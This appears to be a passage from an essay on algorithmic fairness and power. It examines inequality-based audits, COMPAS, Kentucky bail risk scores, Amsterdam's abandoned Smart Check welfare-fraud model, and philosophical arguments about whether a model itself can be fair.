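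With the subsidy, all of the advantaged people hired are suitable but only half of the disadvantaged ones are, so predictive parity fails. Abolishing the subsidy restores parity but raises the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, from 3/16 to 1/2. Abolition would also equalise selection rates, since the employer hires 100% of disadvantaged people and 50% of advantaged people with the subsidy, and 50% of each group without it. So even a metric that ignores merit can fail to account for the inequality that existed between people before hiring.

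Abolition also reduces the number of jobs, from three for every four applicants to two, and the example leaves out whoever paid for the subsidy. Neither point shows that the fairness metrics measure income inequality. Suppose there are only two jobs for every four applicants and the employer gives both to the disadvantaged group. Everyone then has an income of 1 and the variance is zero, although the selection rates are as unequal as possible. A better objection is that half of the people the employer hires would be unsuitable, which would reduce its output. Someone has to decide how much output to give up for a more equal result, and they can't work that out from the variance.

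Better prediction alone can have a similar effect. In another of Kasy and Abebe's examples, an employer knows only which of two groups each applicant belongs to. Suppose 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are suitable, and the wage is low enough that hiring from either group is profitable. The employer hires everyone, so precision is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second. If the employer then learns to identify suitable people perfectly, precision rises to 100% in both groups, but 20% of the first group and 40% of the second lose their jobs.

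They also describe a case in which a law requiring predictive parity increases inequality. Merit is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in the disadvantaged group, and 1 or 2 in the other group. At a wage of 0.7, the employer first hires everyone with a merit of at least 1. To equalise the groups' average merit, it then stops hiring people with a merit of 1 from the second group, and the variance of income rises from about 1.2 to 1.6. This result depends heavily on the wage. At 0.6, the employer would find it cheaper to equalise the averages by hiring the rest of the disadvantaged group, and the variance would fall to 0.75. A fairness requirement can therefore reduce or increase inequality, and we cannot tell which from the metric alone.

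### Whose gains count

We can also work backwards from decisions to the priorities they imply. Suppose a treatment costs $100 per person and would bring a benefit worth $200 to Ann and $400 to Ben, and a decision-maker treats only Ann. If the decision-maker gives each person's benefit a weight and treats anyone whose weighted benefit is more than the cost, Ann's weight must be above 0.5 (100 ÷ 200) and Ben's below 0.25 (100 ÷ 400). The decision-maker is acting as though a dollar's benefit to Ann mattered more than twice as much as a dollar's benefit to Ben.

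We can roughly apply this calculation to the hospital's cut-off if we assume that patients gain from care management in proportion to their number of chronic conditions, which may not be true. At the cut-off, a typical Black patient with 4.8 conditions has the same priority as a typical white patient with 3.8. Under this assumption, the hospital is acting as though an improvement in a Black patient's health were worth about 79% (3.8 ÷ 4.8) as much as the same improvement in a white patient's.

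Kasy and Abebe suggest that these implied welfare weights are one measure of people's "effective social power". But the white patients who benefited had not chosen the target and probably did not know that the program existed, so they exercised no power over anyone here by Lukes's definition. The manufacturer could change the target but has no weight, because the calculation covers only the people the system scores. A low weight may also result from a mistake. If the decision-maker mistakenly thought that Ben would gain only $50, leaving him untreated would not show how much it valued him.

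The weights are better understood as a measure of whose interests a decision served, but they can still be a useful clue to who is able to change it. If a group's weight stays low for years after its members complained, they probably lack the means to change the decision.

Kasy and Abebe also suggest asking directly who owns and controls the data, and who chooses the algorithm and its objective. They draw on the idea from political economy that owning the means of production brings control as well as income. In the CarCorp project, dealers controlled the approval records and credit bureaus held the exact scores, so the company that owned the model could not pursue the target it wanted. In the health case, the manufacturer controlled the target and the hospital controlled the patient records, while the patients controlled neither.

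### Auditing the consequences

Kasy and Abebe propose an audit that estimates how a new decision rule would change inequality or welfare.

1. The auditor chooses an outcome, such as income, a measure of its distribution, such as variance, and a population.
2. For each person, she calculates how much the measure would change if people with that outcome became slightly more common. Statisticians call this the influence function.
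3. She estimates how selection would change this quantity for each kind of person.
4. She compares each person's chance of selection under the old and new rules.
5. She multiplies the change in chance by the estimated effect, averages the results, and scales them by the share of the population that the system covers.

In the subsidy example, average income with the subsidy is 1.25 and the variance is 3/16, so the influence of a person with income y is (y − 1.25)² − 3/16. This is −0.125 for an income of 1 and 1.375 for an income of 0. Abolition moves the unsuitable disadvantaged applicants from an income of 1 to 0, which raises their influence by 1.5. They are a quarter of the applicants, so the estimated increase in variance is 0.375. The true increase is 0.3125. The estimate differs because the method is an approximation that works best for small changes, and abolishing the subsidy is a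 large change.

An audit's result also depends on the auditor's choices. An audit of Impact Pro that used cost as the outcome and the hospital's existing patients as the population could miss most of what went wrong.

Kasy and Abebe applied their approach to COMPAS, the score at the centre of the dispute over error rates. They compared the actual scores, where anything above 4 counts as high, with two hypothetical alternatives. In the first, which they call affirmative action, they lowered each Black defendant's score by one point and raised each white defendant's by one. In the second, everyone who reoffended within two years received the maximum score of 10 and everyone else a 1.

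| | Affirmative action | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of high scores, Black defendants | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Precision of high scores, white defendants | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Mean days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Racial gap in mean days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Range of the middle half of defendants, in days | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

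Predictive parity improves from left to right. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between and within racial groups increases at each step. The overall spread increases, but the racial gap nearly doubles at the first step and then falls by half a day. Their figures support the claim that a fairer score by this metric can go with a larger racial gap, but not the claim that perfect prediction would widen the actual gap.

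Kasy and Abebe estimated the jail times by comparing defendants with the same recorded race, sex, age, criminal history and level of charge, and treating the remaining differences in their scores as unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. If judges knew, for instance, that some high-scoring defendants had threatened a witness, the method would attribute to the score some jail time that the threats caused.

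The perfect scores are also unusually extreme. About as many defendants receive a high score as before (48% compared with 49%), but all of them now receive a 10. This probably explains some of the increase in both average jail time, from 43.6 to 56.7 days, and spread. The simulation also counts days in jail but not crimes prevented. Someone might accept a wider spread if the people held longest would otherwise have hurt somebody.

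### General-purpose models

CarCorp and the maker of Impact Pro each chose a target for one kind of decision. In 2025 and 2026, a developer of general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a model that many businesses use for their own purposes. In training, the developer rewards some answers over others, using ratings from people, other models or automatic checks. It also writes rules of conduct for the model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. A business that builds on the model can add instructions and change some of its default behaviour, within limits the developer sets.

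Suppose an employer gives such a model a pile of applications and asks for the most promising ones. CarCorp's staff had to turn "quality" into something they could predict before they could build anything, but this employer can skip that step because the model will produce a ranking even if no one has defined "promising". The health program had a column of labels that an outsider could examine, but here there may be none. The developer trained the model to do well on many different tasks and may never have considered what makes a good warehouse manager, while the employer wrote only one vague sentence. If the ranking turns out to be unfair, the developer and the employer can each blame the other.

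An employer can take back some control by writing explicit criteria and checking the rankings against them. Kasy and Abebe's audit could also work here, given data on what happens to applicants afterwards. But the developer can retrain the model, perhaps for reasons unrelated to hiring, and so change the rankings for every employer that uses it. An applicant whom the new version underrates could then lose her chance at many firms at once.

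The power this gives a developer over businesses depends on their alternatives. A business that dislikes a rule can switch to a competing developer or, if it has the staff and computers, download a model with openly available weights and retrain it for its own objective. Job applicants cannot choose which model an employer uses. If the developer publishes its rules, applicants and other outsiders can at least object to specific ones and check the model's behaviour against them. But the developer still decides whether to change the rules, and outsiders usually cannot examine the scoring used in training, which may affect the model's behaviour as much as the rules do.

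## Who controls a system in use: courts in Kentucky and welfare in Amsterdam

An organisation with a finished model still has to decide whether to use it, what score should trigger action, who may overrule it, and how the people it scores can challenge the result. The same model can affect people very differently, because one office may ignore a score that another treats as final. Researchers have studied these decisions in Kentucky's courts, and journalists have followed them in Amsterdam's welfare department, which tried unusually hard to build a fair model.

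### Thresholds, discretion and appeals

A threshold determines which mistakes an organisation makes more often. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites a study by Jon Kleinberg and others that simulated using predictions in place of judges' bail decisions. The predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing how many defendants went to jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Someone has to decide how to divide the gain between less crime and less jailing, because the predictions don't determine it.

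To inform that choice, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson surveyed people on whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk score can identify people that dangerous. Different questions might produce different answers, but a court that sets a cut-off puts a value on liberty even if it never asks such questions.

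The right to overrule a model can help or harm the people it scores. Judges often depart from risk scores for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study that Narayanan cites, 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm's predictions when they overruled it, apparently because they had information it lacked. This suggests that most judges did not improve on the predictions when they overruled the algorithm.

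The right to overrule a system can also protect its vendor. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that some vendors promise full automation and then, when errors emerge, point to fine print requiring a person to make the final decision. A clerk who handles hundreds of cases a day may have that authority but no time to use it.

Narayanan is particularly concerned about explanations and appeals, which apply to individual decisions. A bias audit before launch does not help someone the system later wrongly accuses. In his view, campaigners have found it easier to get organisations to fix statistical disparities than to offer proper appeals. Appeals need staff, and organisations often automate to reduce staff.

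### Judges in Kentucky

Kentucky has used a formal score to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In 2011 a state law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. A 2018 article by Stevenson studied the effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. It found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

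White defendants gained more than Black defendants. In the passage that Narayanan quotes, Stevenson attributes this difference to the judges, not to the score that a fairness researcher might suspect. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within the same county, release increased by similar amounts for Black and white defendants.

Invented figures for two counties show how this can happen.

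| | White defendants | Black defendants | Increase in release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 | 10 percentage points |
| Urban county | 500 | 500 | 2 percentage points |

The rural judges release another 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and the urban judges another 10 of each. Across both counties, the release rate rises by 7.1 points for white defendants (100 of 1,400) and by 3.3 points for Black defendants (20 of 600). The racial gap widens by almost four points, although each judge responded the same way to white and Black defendants. An audit of the score alone would not find the cause, and it would be more useful to ask why the urban judges changed so little.

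In a later study, the economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the score from the effect of the advice that came with it. From June 2011, judges also received a recommendation not to set money bail in lower-risk cases, so that those defendants could leave jail without posting money. Albright compared cases on either side of the score cut-off, before and after the recommendation was introduced. Because Kentucky was already using scores, a change that affected only the cases below the cut-off could be attributed to the recommendation.

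The recommendation increased lenient bail by 50%. Albright argues that it gave judges "cover", since a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who followed official advice. So officials who never met a defendant could influence bail by changing how risky it was for a judge to be lenient. This is close to Foucault's idea of power as action upon the actions of others, who remain free to refuse, as the judges were.

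Judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This can be true even if both groups in a county gained equally. Suppose lenient bail rose from 40% to 60% for white defendants and from 30% to 50% for Black defendants with the same scores. Both rates rose by 20 percentage points, but judges still reject the recommendation for half of the Black defendants and only 40% of the white ones. The studies also measure different things, since a judge may set bail that a defendant cannot pay.

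### What Amsterdam set out to do

Amsterdam designed its model after a national scandal. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives this background to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

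The city began work on its own system, Smart Check, in the same year. When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

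Smart Check was to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It also wanted the system to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching errors before they received money they would have to repay.

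The developers used an "explainable boosting machine", a model whose predictions people can trace to particular features. It used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

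Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on Smart Check, describes how staff reviewed flagged applications before any could be rejected. One enforcement employee checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision. Staff could also send an application for investigation when the model had not flagged it. They received training and instructions intended to stop them from trusting the model too much.

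The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The records also covered only people someone had already decided to investigate.

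### A council that could advise

Smart Check's developers consulted the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which all approved, but the Participation Council did not. City staff first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 to the council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others who represented recipients' interests. After the council gave feedback, staff reduced the number of variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age.

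The members still objected to the project itself. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters, "We distrusted it from the start". After six months, the council stopped working with the developers.

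The point about proportion has a statistical basis. Suppose a screening tool catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, it will flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 others, so about four out of five flagged applicants will not have committed fraud. The city could reply that caseworkers face the same problem, and that it was also looking for serious mistakes by honest people, which are more common than fraud.

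The council could not make the city accept its view. Gemeente Amsterdam (2015), the ordinance that set out its role, entitled it to early consultation on policy proposals and to give advice whether or not the city asked. The city's executive decided what to do with the advice, and went ahead with Smart Check. In Lukes's terms, the council could put the issue on the agenda but did not take part in the decision. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion" about welfare in the group.

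Elected politicians had little influence at this stage either. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said staff were informing councillors rather than asking them to vote.

### Which mistakes to equalise

The city also had to choose a fairness metric. It decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because investigating people without cause harms them and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. Lighthouse Reports obtained the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

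| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's metric) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city argued that the false discovery rate reflects the model's efficiency more than its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

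The figures also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. Because these base rates differ so much, the metrics were bound to conflict, as Chouldechova's identity shows for two similar measures.

Even if the city's metric had been equal for both groups, honest non-Dutch applicants would have been more likely to face an investigation than honest Dutch applicants. Suppose the developers had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the Dutch figure. Only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so the model would still have flagged 34% of them, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts. Officials made the political choice between equalizing the overall burden on each group and equalizing the risk to honest applicants.

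### Reweighting and the pilot

The first model's bias became clear in May 2022, in a test on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which is unusual. They showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and people with Dutch nationality.

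To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had considered worth investigating and more weight to other non-Western applicants. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This made the model less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with a problem application. The method did not require nationality to be one of the features.

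On the city's metric, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that disparity widened. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that migrant women might fare badly even if migrants as a whole did not, which is the kind of disparity that tests of subgroup fairness are designed to find.

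In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, with consequences for the applicants. The Algorithm Register gives the pilot's dates as April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The model also failed to meet the city's other aims. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Pulitzer Center writes that a person reviewed each application at the same time, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

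### What statistics explains

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, because the model had learned from data in which investigation-worthy cases were far more common than among ordinary applicants. A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of the training cases are investigation-worthy and that, within those data, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance. The odds are then 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applicants are investigation-worthy, and the features are otherwise equally informative, the odds shrink to

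1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9%. To flag only applicants with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to move the threshold to about 0.94. The true share of investigation-worthy applicants is unknown, since 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but a threshold of 0.56 would be far too low for any figure close to that.

The city could easily have raised the threshold, which should have reduced the number of investigations but would not necessarily have corrected the bias. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though the pool of applicants may have changed in the year or more since the applications used in the earlier test.

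Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a rate about 22% higher for women. A model that was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If there were more wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be less likely to be due to chance. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have shown whether the reversal was real.

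The training labels had a more basic problem. Past investigations contain no information about people whom nobody suspected, and reweighting cannot supply it. In November 2023, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues advised Dutch authorities that profile welfare recipients to use random samples alongside their models (*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). A random sample would show how common errors are in each group, whatever caseworkers had believed. But the city would have to investigate people it had no reason to suspect, as it did until 2007 by visiting every applicant at home. Statistics cannot settle whether better data justify that intrusion.

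### What only the institution explains

A perfectly calibrated Smart Check would still have been a tool for deciding whom to investigate. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a system might use some of the same records and methods. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should deal with more pressing problems. The cost of living had risen faster than benefits, recipients had to document every life change that might affect their eligibility, and they felt the city distrusted them.

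The city had limited freedom to respond. A spokesperson said that the national welfare system "creates distrust" and obliges municipalities to punish people. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from 2024 to the city council, notes that national rules treat every failure to provide required information as fraud. The executive planned in the letter to lower fines and to stop calling people fraudsters over small mistakes. National lawmakers therefore held some of the power over Smart Check's target, and no audit of the model would have identified them.

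The institution also explains why the city stopped the pilot when it did. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, said that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. After the childcare scandal, any alderman would probably have felt the same pressure. The Participation Council had warned of discrimination almost two years earlier but could not stop the project, while one official was able to end it once the city's own figures showed discrimination.

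The people involved drew different lessons. Bodaar said it may have been a mistake to start with such a complicated system, and that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart thought no amount of testing could have saved what was "fundamentally a bad idea". IJmker worried that all the protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

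Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that stopping was also a decision, because it meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. They are right that a biased model can still be better than the people it replaces, but the pilot gave no sign that this one was. The model increased investigations without finding problems much more reliably, so the city had grounds to stop it even if the bias was due to chance.

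De Zwart's conclusion is also stronger than the pilot's evidence supports, because a test with a badly placed threshold cannot show that every such model would fail. He has a better argument that does not depend on the results. He doubts that a government may legitimately use past data to judge how its citizens will behave.

### After the pilot

The sources give different dates for the end of Smart Check. Groot Wassink told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the whole project in autumn 2024, "nearly a year" after the reporters began their work. But they sent their first request for records in January 2023, so "2024" may be an error for 2023. November 2023 is better supported, and Groot Wassink was already explaining the termination to the council a few months later. The Algorithm Register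 lists Smart Check as "out of use" with an end date of September 2023, probably because the pilot was over by then. The entry still includes the city's earlier statements that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The 2024 draft letter lists other safeguards: a second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take training on prejudice, and the department does not ask about religion or origin. The second person may catch an individual error, but nobody can see from one file whether caseworkers investigate women more often than men. The city found that pattern only because the Smart Check team had counted wrong flags by group.

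Complaints are unlikely to reveal it either. From 2021 to 2023, the department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people, and since 2020 only four complaints had mentioned discrimination in the subject description. Applicants can complain about their own treatment and appeal against a decision on their benefits. But if the city investigates someone without cause and then approves their application, they have no refusal to appeal against, and they cannot know how often the city investigates other people.

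The Participation Council no longer exists. Gemeente Amsterdam revoked its ordinance in 2024 (*intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*). The executive had proposed this about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, but the timing alone does not show that the two were connected. The city now cites the council as an example of citizen participation. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits it with "valuable input" on the algorithm and mentions that the city later discontinued Smart Check, but not that the council had asked it to.

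A successor followed in early 2025, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The executive appoints the new council's six to twelve members and its independent chair. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The explanatory notes say that this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes those who know most about Smart Check. The new council can advise on the city's plans and projects, which would include another algorithm, and it receives staff support. It has six weeks to answer a request for advice and can extend this once by up to four weeks. The executive must explicitly take advice into account if it arrives on time, but it still makes the decision.

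## Whether a model can be fair apart from its use

Smart Check's developers tried to build a fair model, while some of their critics thought the city should not profile welfare applicants at all. They disagreed partly about what sort of thing can be fair. One view is that only a model together with the people and institutions that use it can be fair.

1. Fairness concerns how others treat people and what people receive.
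2. Both depend on the institution that uses a model as well as on the model.
3. The same model can therefore belong to a fair arrangement or to an unfair one.
4. So fairness is not a property of the model alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* illustrates the third step with COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. Its higher false positive rate for Black defendants seems unfair to them if a high score can keep them in jail. But if officials used the score to decide whom to offer helpful services, the same mistakes would lead them to offer help to more Black defendants, and any complaint would be for white defendants to make.

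Judges in different Kentucky counties responded differently to the same score, so it is hard to deny that institutions matter. The claim that a prediction can be unfair only through its use is less secure. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) mentions the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his club in 1995 when a woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers think that such a belief can itself wrong someone, even if the person who holds it never acts on it. If they are right, a prediction might be unfair before anyone uses it.

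The word "alone" also makes the conclusion weaker than it may sound. The argument shows that a good model cannot guarantee fairness, but we can still fault a model that makes an arrangement unfair, for instance by adding points to a defendant's score because the defendant is Black.

### Five ways to overlook the institution

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them. They blame the confusion between the two on abstraction, computer science's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out its surroundings. They describe five "traps" that result.

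In the framing trap, researchers leave out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair. Suppose a developer guarantees that its bail tool recommends release for 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants. Of the defendants recommended for release, judges release 90% of those who are white and 70% of those who are Black, and they release nobody else. The courts then release 54% of all white defendants and 42% of all Black defendants, even though the developer's guarantee about the recommendations holds.

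People fall into the portability trap when they move a tool or a fairness method to a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers prize code that works anywhere, and the same software can predict reoffending, loan defaults or poor performance at work. But a method that equalises miss rates might protect patients in a screening programme, where a miss leaves an ill person untreated, and do little for defendants in a bail court, where false positives are the harmful mistakes. Selbst and colleagues compare this with generators and light bulbs that engineers developed in France, which failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity.

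A formula can also replace the idea it was meant to express, a mistake called the formalism trap. A US employer breaks the law if it fires a worker because of her race, but it may be free to fire her for another reason. The outcome is the same, so a metric calculated from outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. Similarly, the four-fifths rule is only the first step in a legal process. An employer whose test fails the rule can argue that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. Software that enforces the 80% ratio leaves out these later steps.

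The ripple effect trap is to assume that people will behave as before once a tool is introduced. Courts sentence offenders for several reasons, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution, but a risk score covers only the risk of another crime. Judges who see the score may give that risk more weight. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, point out that this would change policy without public discussion. People can also use new technology in existing power struggles. When two hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them to continue a dispute over who could run the machines and interpret the results.

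Finally, people who start from a technology may never ask whether the problem needs one. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap. A court that worries about missed hearings might commission a model to predict who will fail to appear. But defendants may miss hearings largely because they are poor. If they can't afford the journey or a day without wages, the court could pay their fares or hold hearings in the evening. Improving the model's accuracy would not lead the court to those options.

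Designers cannot model everything, so Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one social element, such as how judges respond to a score, and stating clearly which parts of the system a guarantee covers. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) propose a fuller method, in which developers and affected people jointly map the causes of a problem. Both approaches still require someone to decide what counts as part of the system.

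### The charge of a category error

Narayanan thinks that debates about whether an algorithm is fair come close to a category error, because an algorithm's statistical properties have so little bearing on what happens to people. A category error applies a term to the wrong kind of thing, as in asking how much Tuesday weighs.

Even if journalists had investigated COMPAS and found no racial disparity, its use might still be unjust. Some people object to jailing anyone for what they might do in future, because they think the state should treat people as responsible for their own choices. Equal error rates would not answer that objection. Green and Hu add that COMPAS often misjudged defendants of both races, and a defendant could fairly complain about that even if they were treated no worse than anyone else.

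A similar problem can arise in hiring. Narayanan describes a screening game that measures how long applicants wait before popping a virtual balloon. Employers use these tests mainly for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who design them. A game could treat all its players equally and still burden mostly poorer people. An audit of the game would miss this because better-paid applicants rarely play it.

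He would rather study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which officials set policy that staff and software apply to individuals. He compares them with traditional bureaucracies at three levels.

| Level | Traditional bureaucracy | Algorithmic bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Officials work them out while choosing policies and rarely state them | Someone must state them explicitly |
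| Policies | Rules that give priority to broad categories of people | Machine-learning models, rules in software, or both |
| Individual decisions | Front-line staff apply the rules with some discretion | Staff and software decide together |

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the difficulty with goals in a 1959 article. He argued that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, and that they learn how much they care about speed or accuracy, for instance, only when they choose between actual policies. An objective function requires a ranking in advance. Narayanan writes that the move to algorithms in allocating organs for transplant has favoured the total benefit to patients over other considerations, such as who is most deserving, with little public debate.

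At the level of policy, he wants organisations to compare spending on the model with other uses of the money. Under some conditions, a welfare office would do more good by helping more people than by identifying the neediest a little more accurately. For individual decisions, his example is a Facebook moderator who saw a picture of a white family with a Black child, with a caption implying that the child was a pet. She could not persuade her manager to remove it, because the rules did not cover a meaning that came from the picture and caption together. More discretion would have let her act on what she saw.

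This programme would be worthwhile even if the charge of a category error were exaggerated, as I think it must be when taken literally. A literal category error, such as saying that Tuesday weighs more than Wednesday, is meaningless, but anyone can understand the complaint that a score adds points for being Black. The same reasoning would also imply that a court cannot be fair or unfair, because its treatment of defendants depends on the police, the legislature and the local schools. If we can sensibly call a court unfair even though it is part of a larger system, we need a further reason not to say the same of a model.

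Narayanan's essay appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with a companion chapter by Margaret Mitchell. Shea's (2026) review of the book shows that Mitchell's chapter offers little opposition, because she also holds that fairness exists only within contexts. Hedden makes the best case for the opposing view.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden asks whether a plainly fair predictor could fail the usual statistical tests of fairness. In his thought experiment, organisers give each person a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label stating its chance of landing heads. The organisers then send people at random to room A or room B, and want to predict whose coin will land heads.

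The organisers can expect the most accurate predictions from reading the label on each person's coin. Someone whose coin is labelled 0.75 gets a score of 0.75, and the organisers predict heads for every score above 0.5. They ignore which room a person is in. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

Suppose that room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose each group's coins land heads at exactly the rate on their label. In room A, the organisers predict heads for 12 people and are right about 9 of them, and 1 of the other 8 gets heads. In room B, they predict heads for 10 people and are right about 6, and 4 of the other 10 get heads.

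| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who get heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

This method violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collected from the literature. It satisfies only calibration, since 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the same holds for every other score. The impossibility theorems can't explain the violations, because the base rates here are equal. The organisers make more mistakes in room B because its coins are closer to even and so harder to predict.

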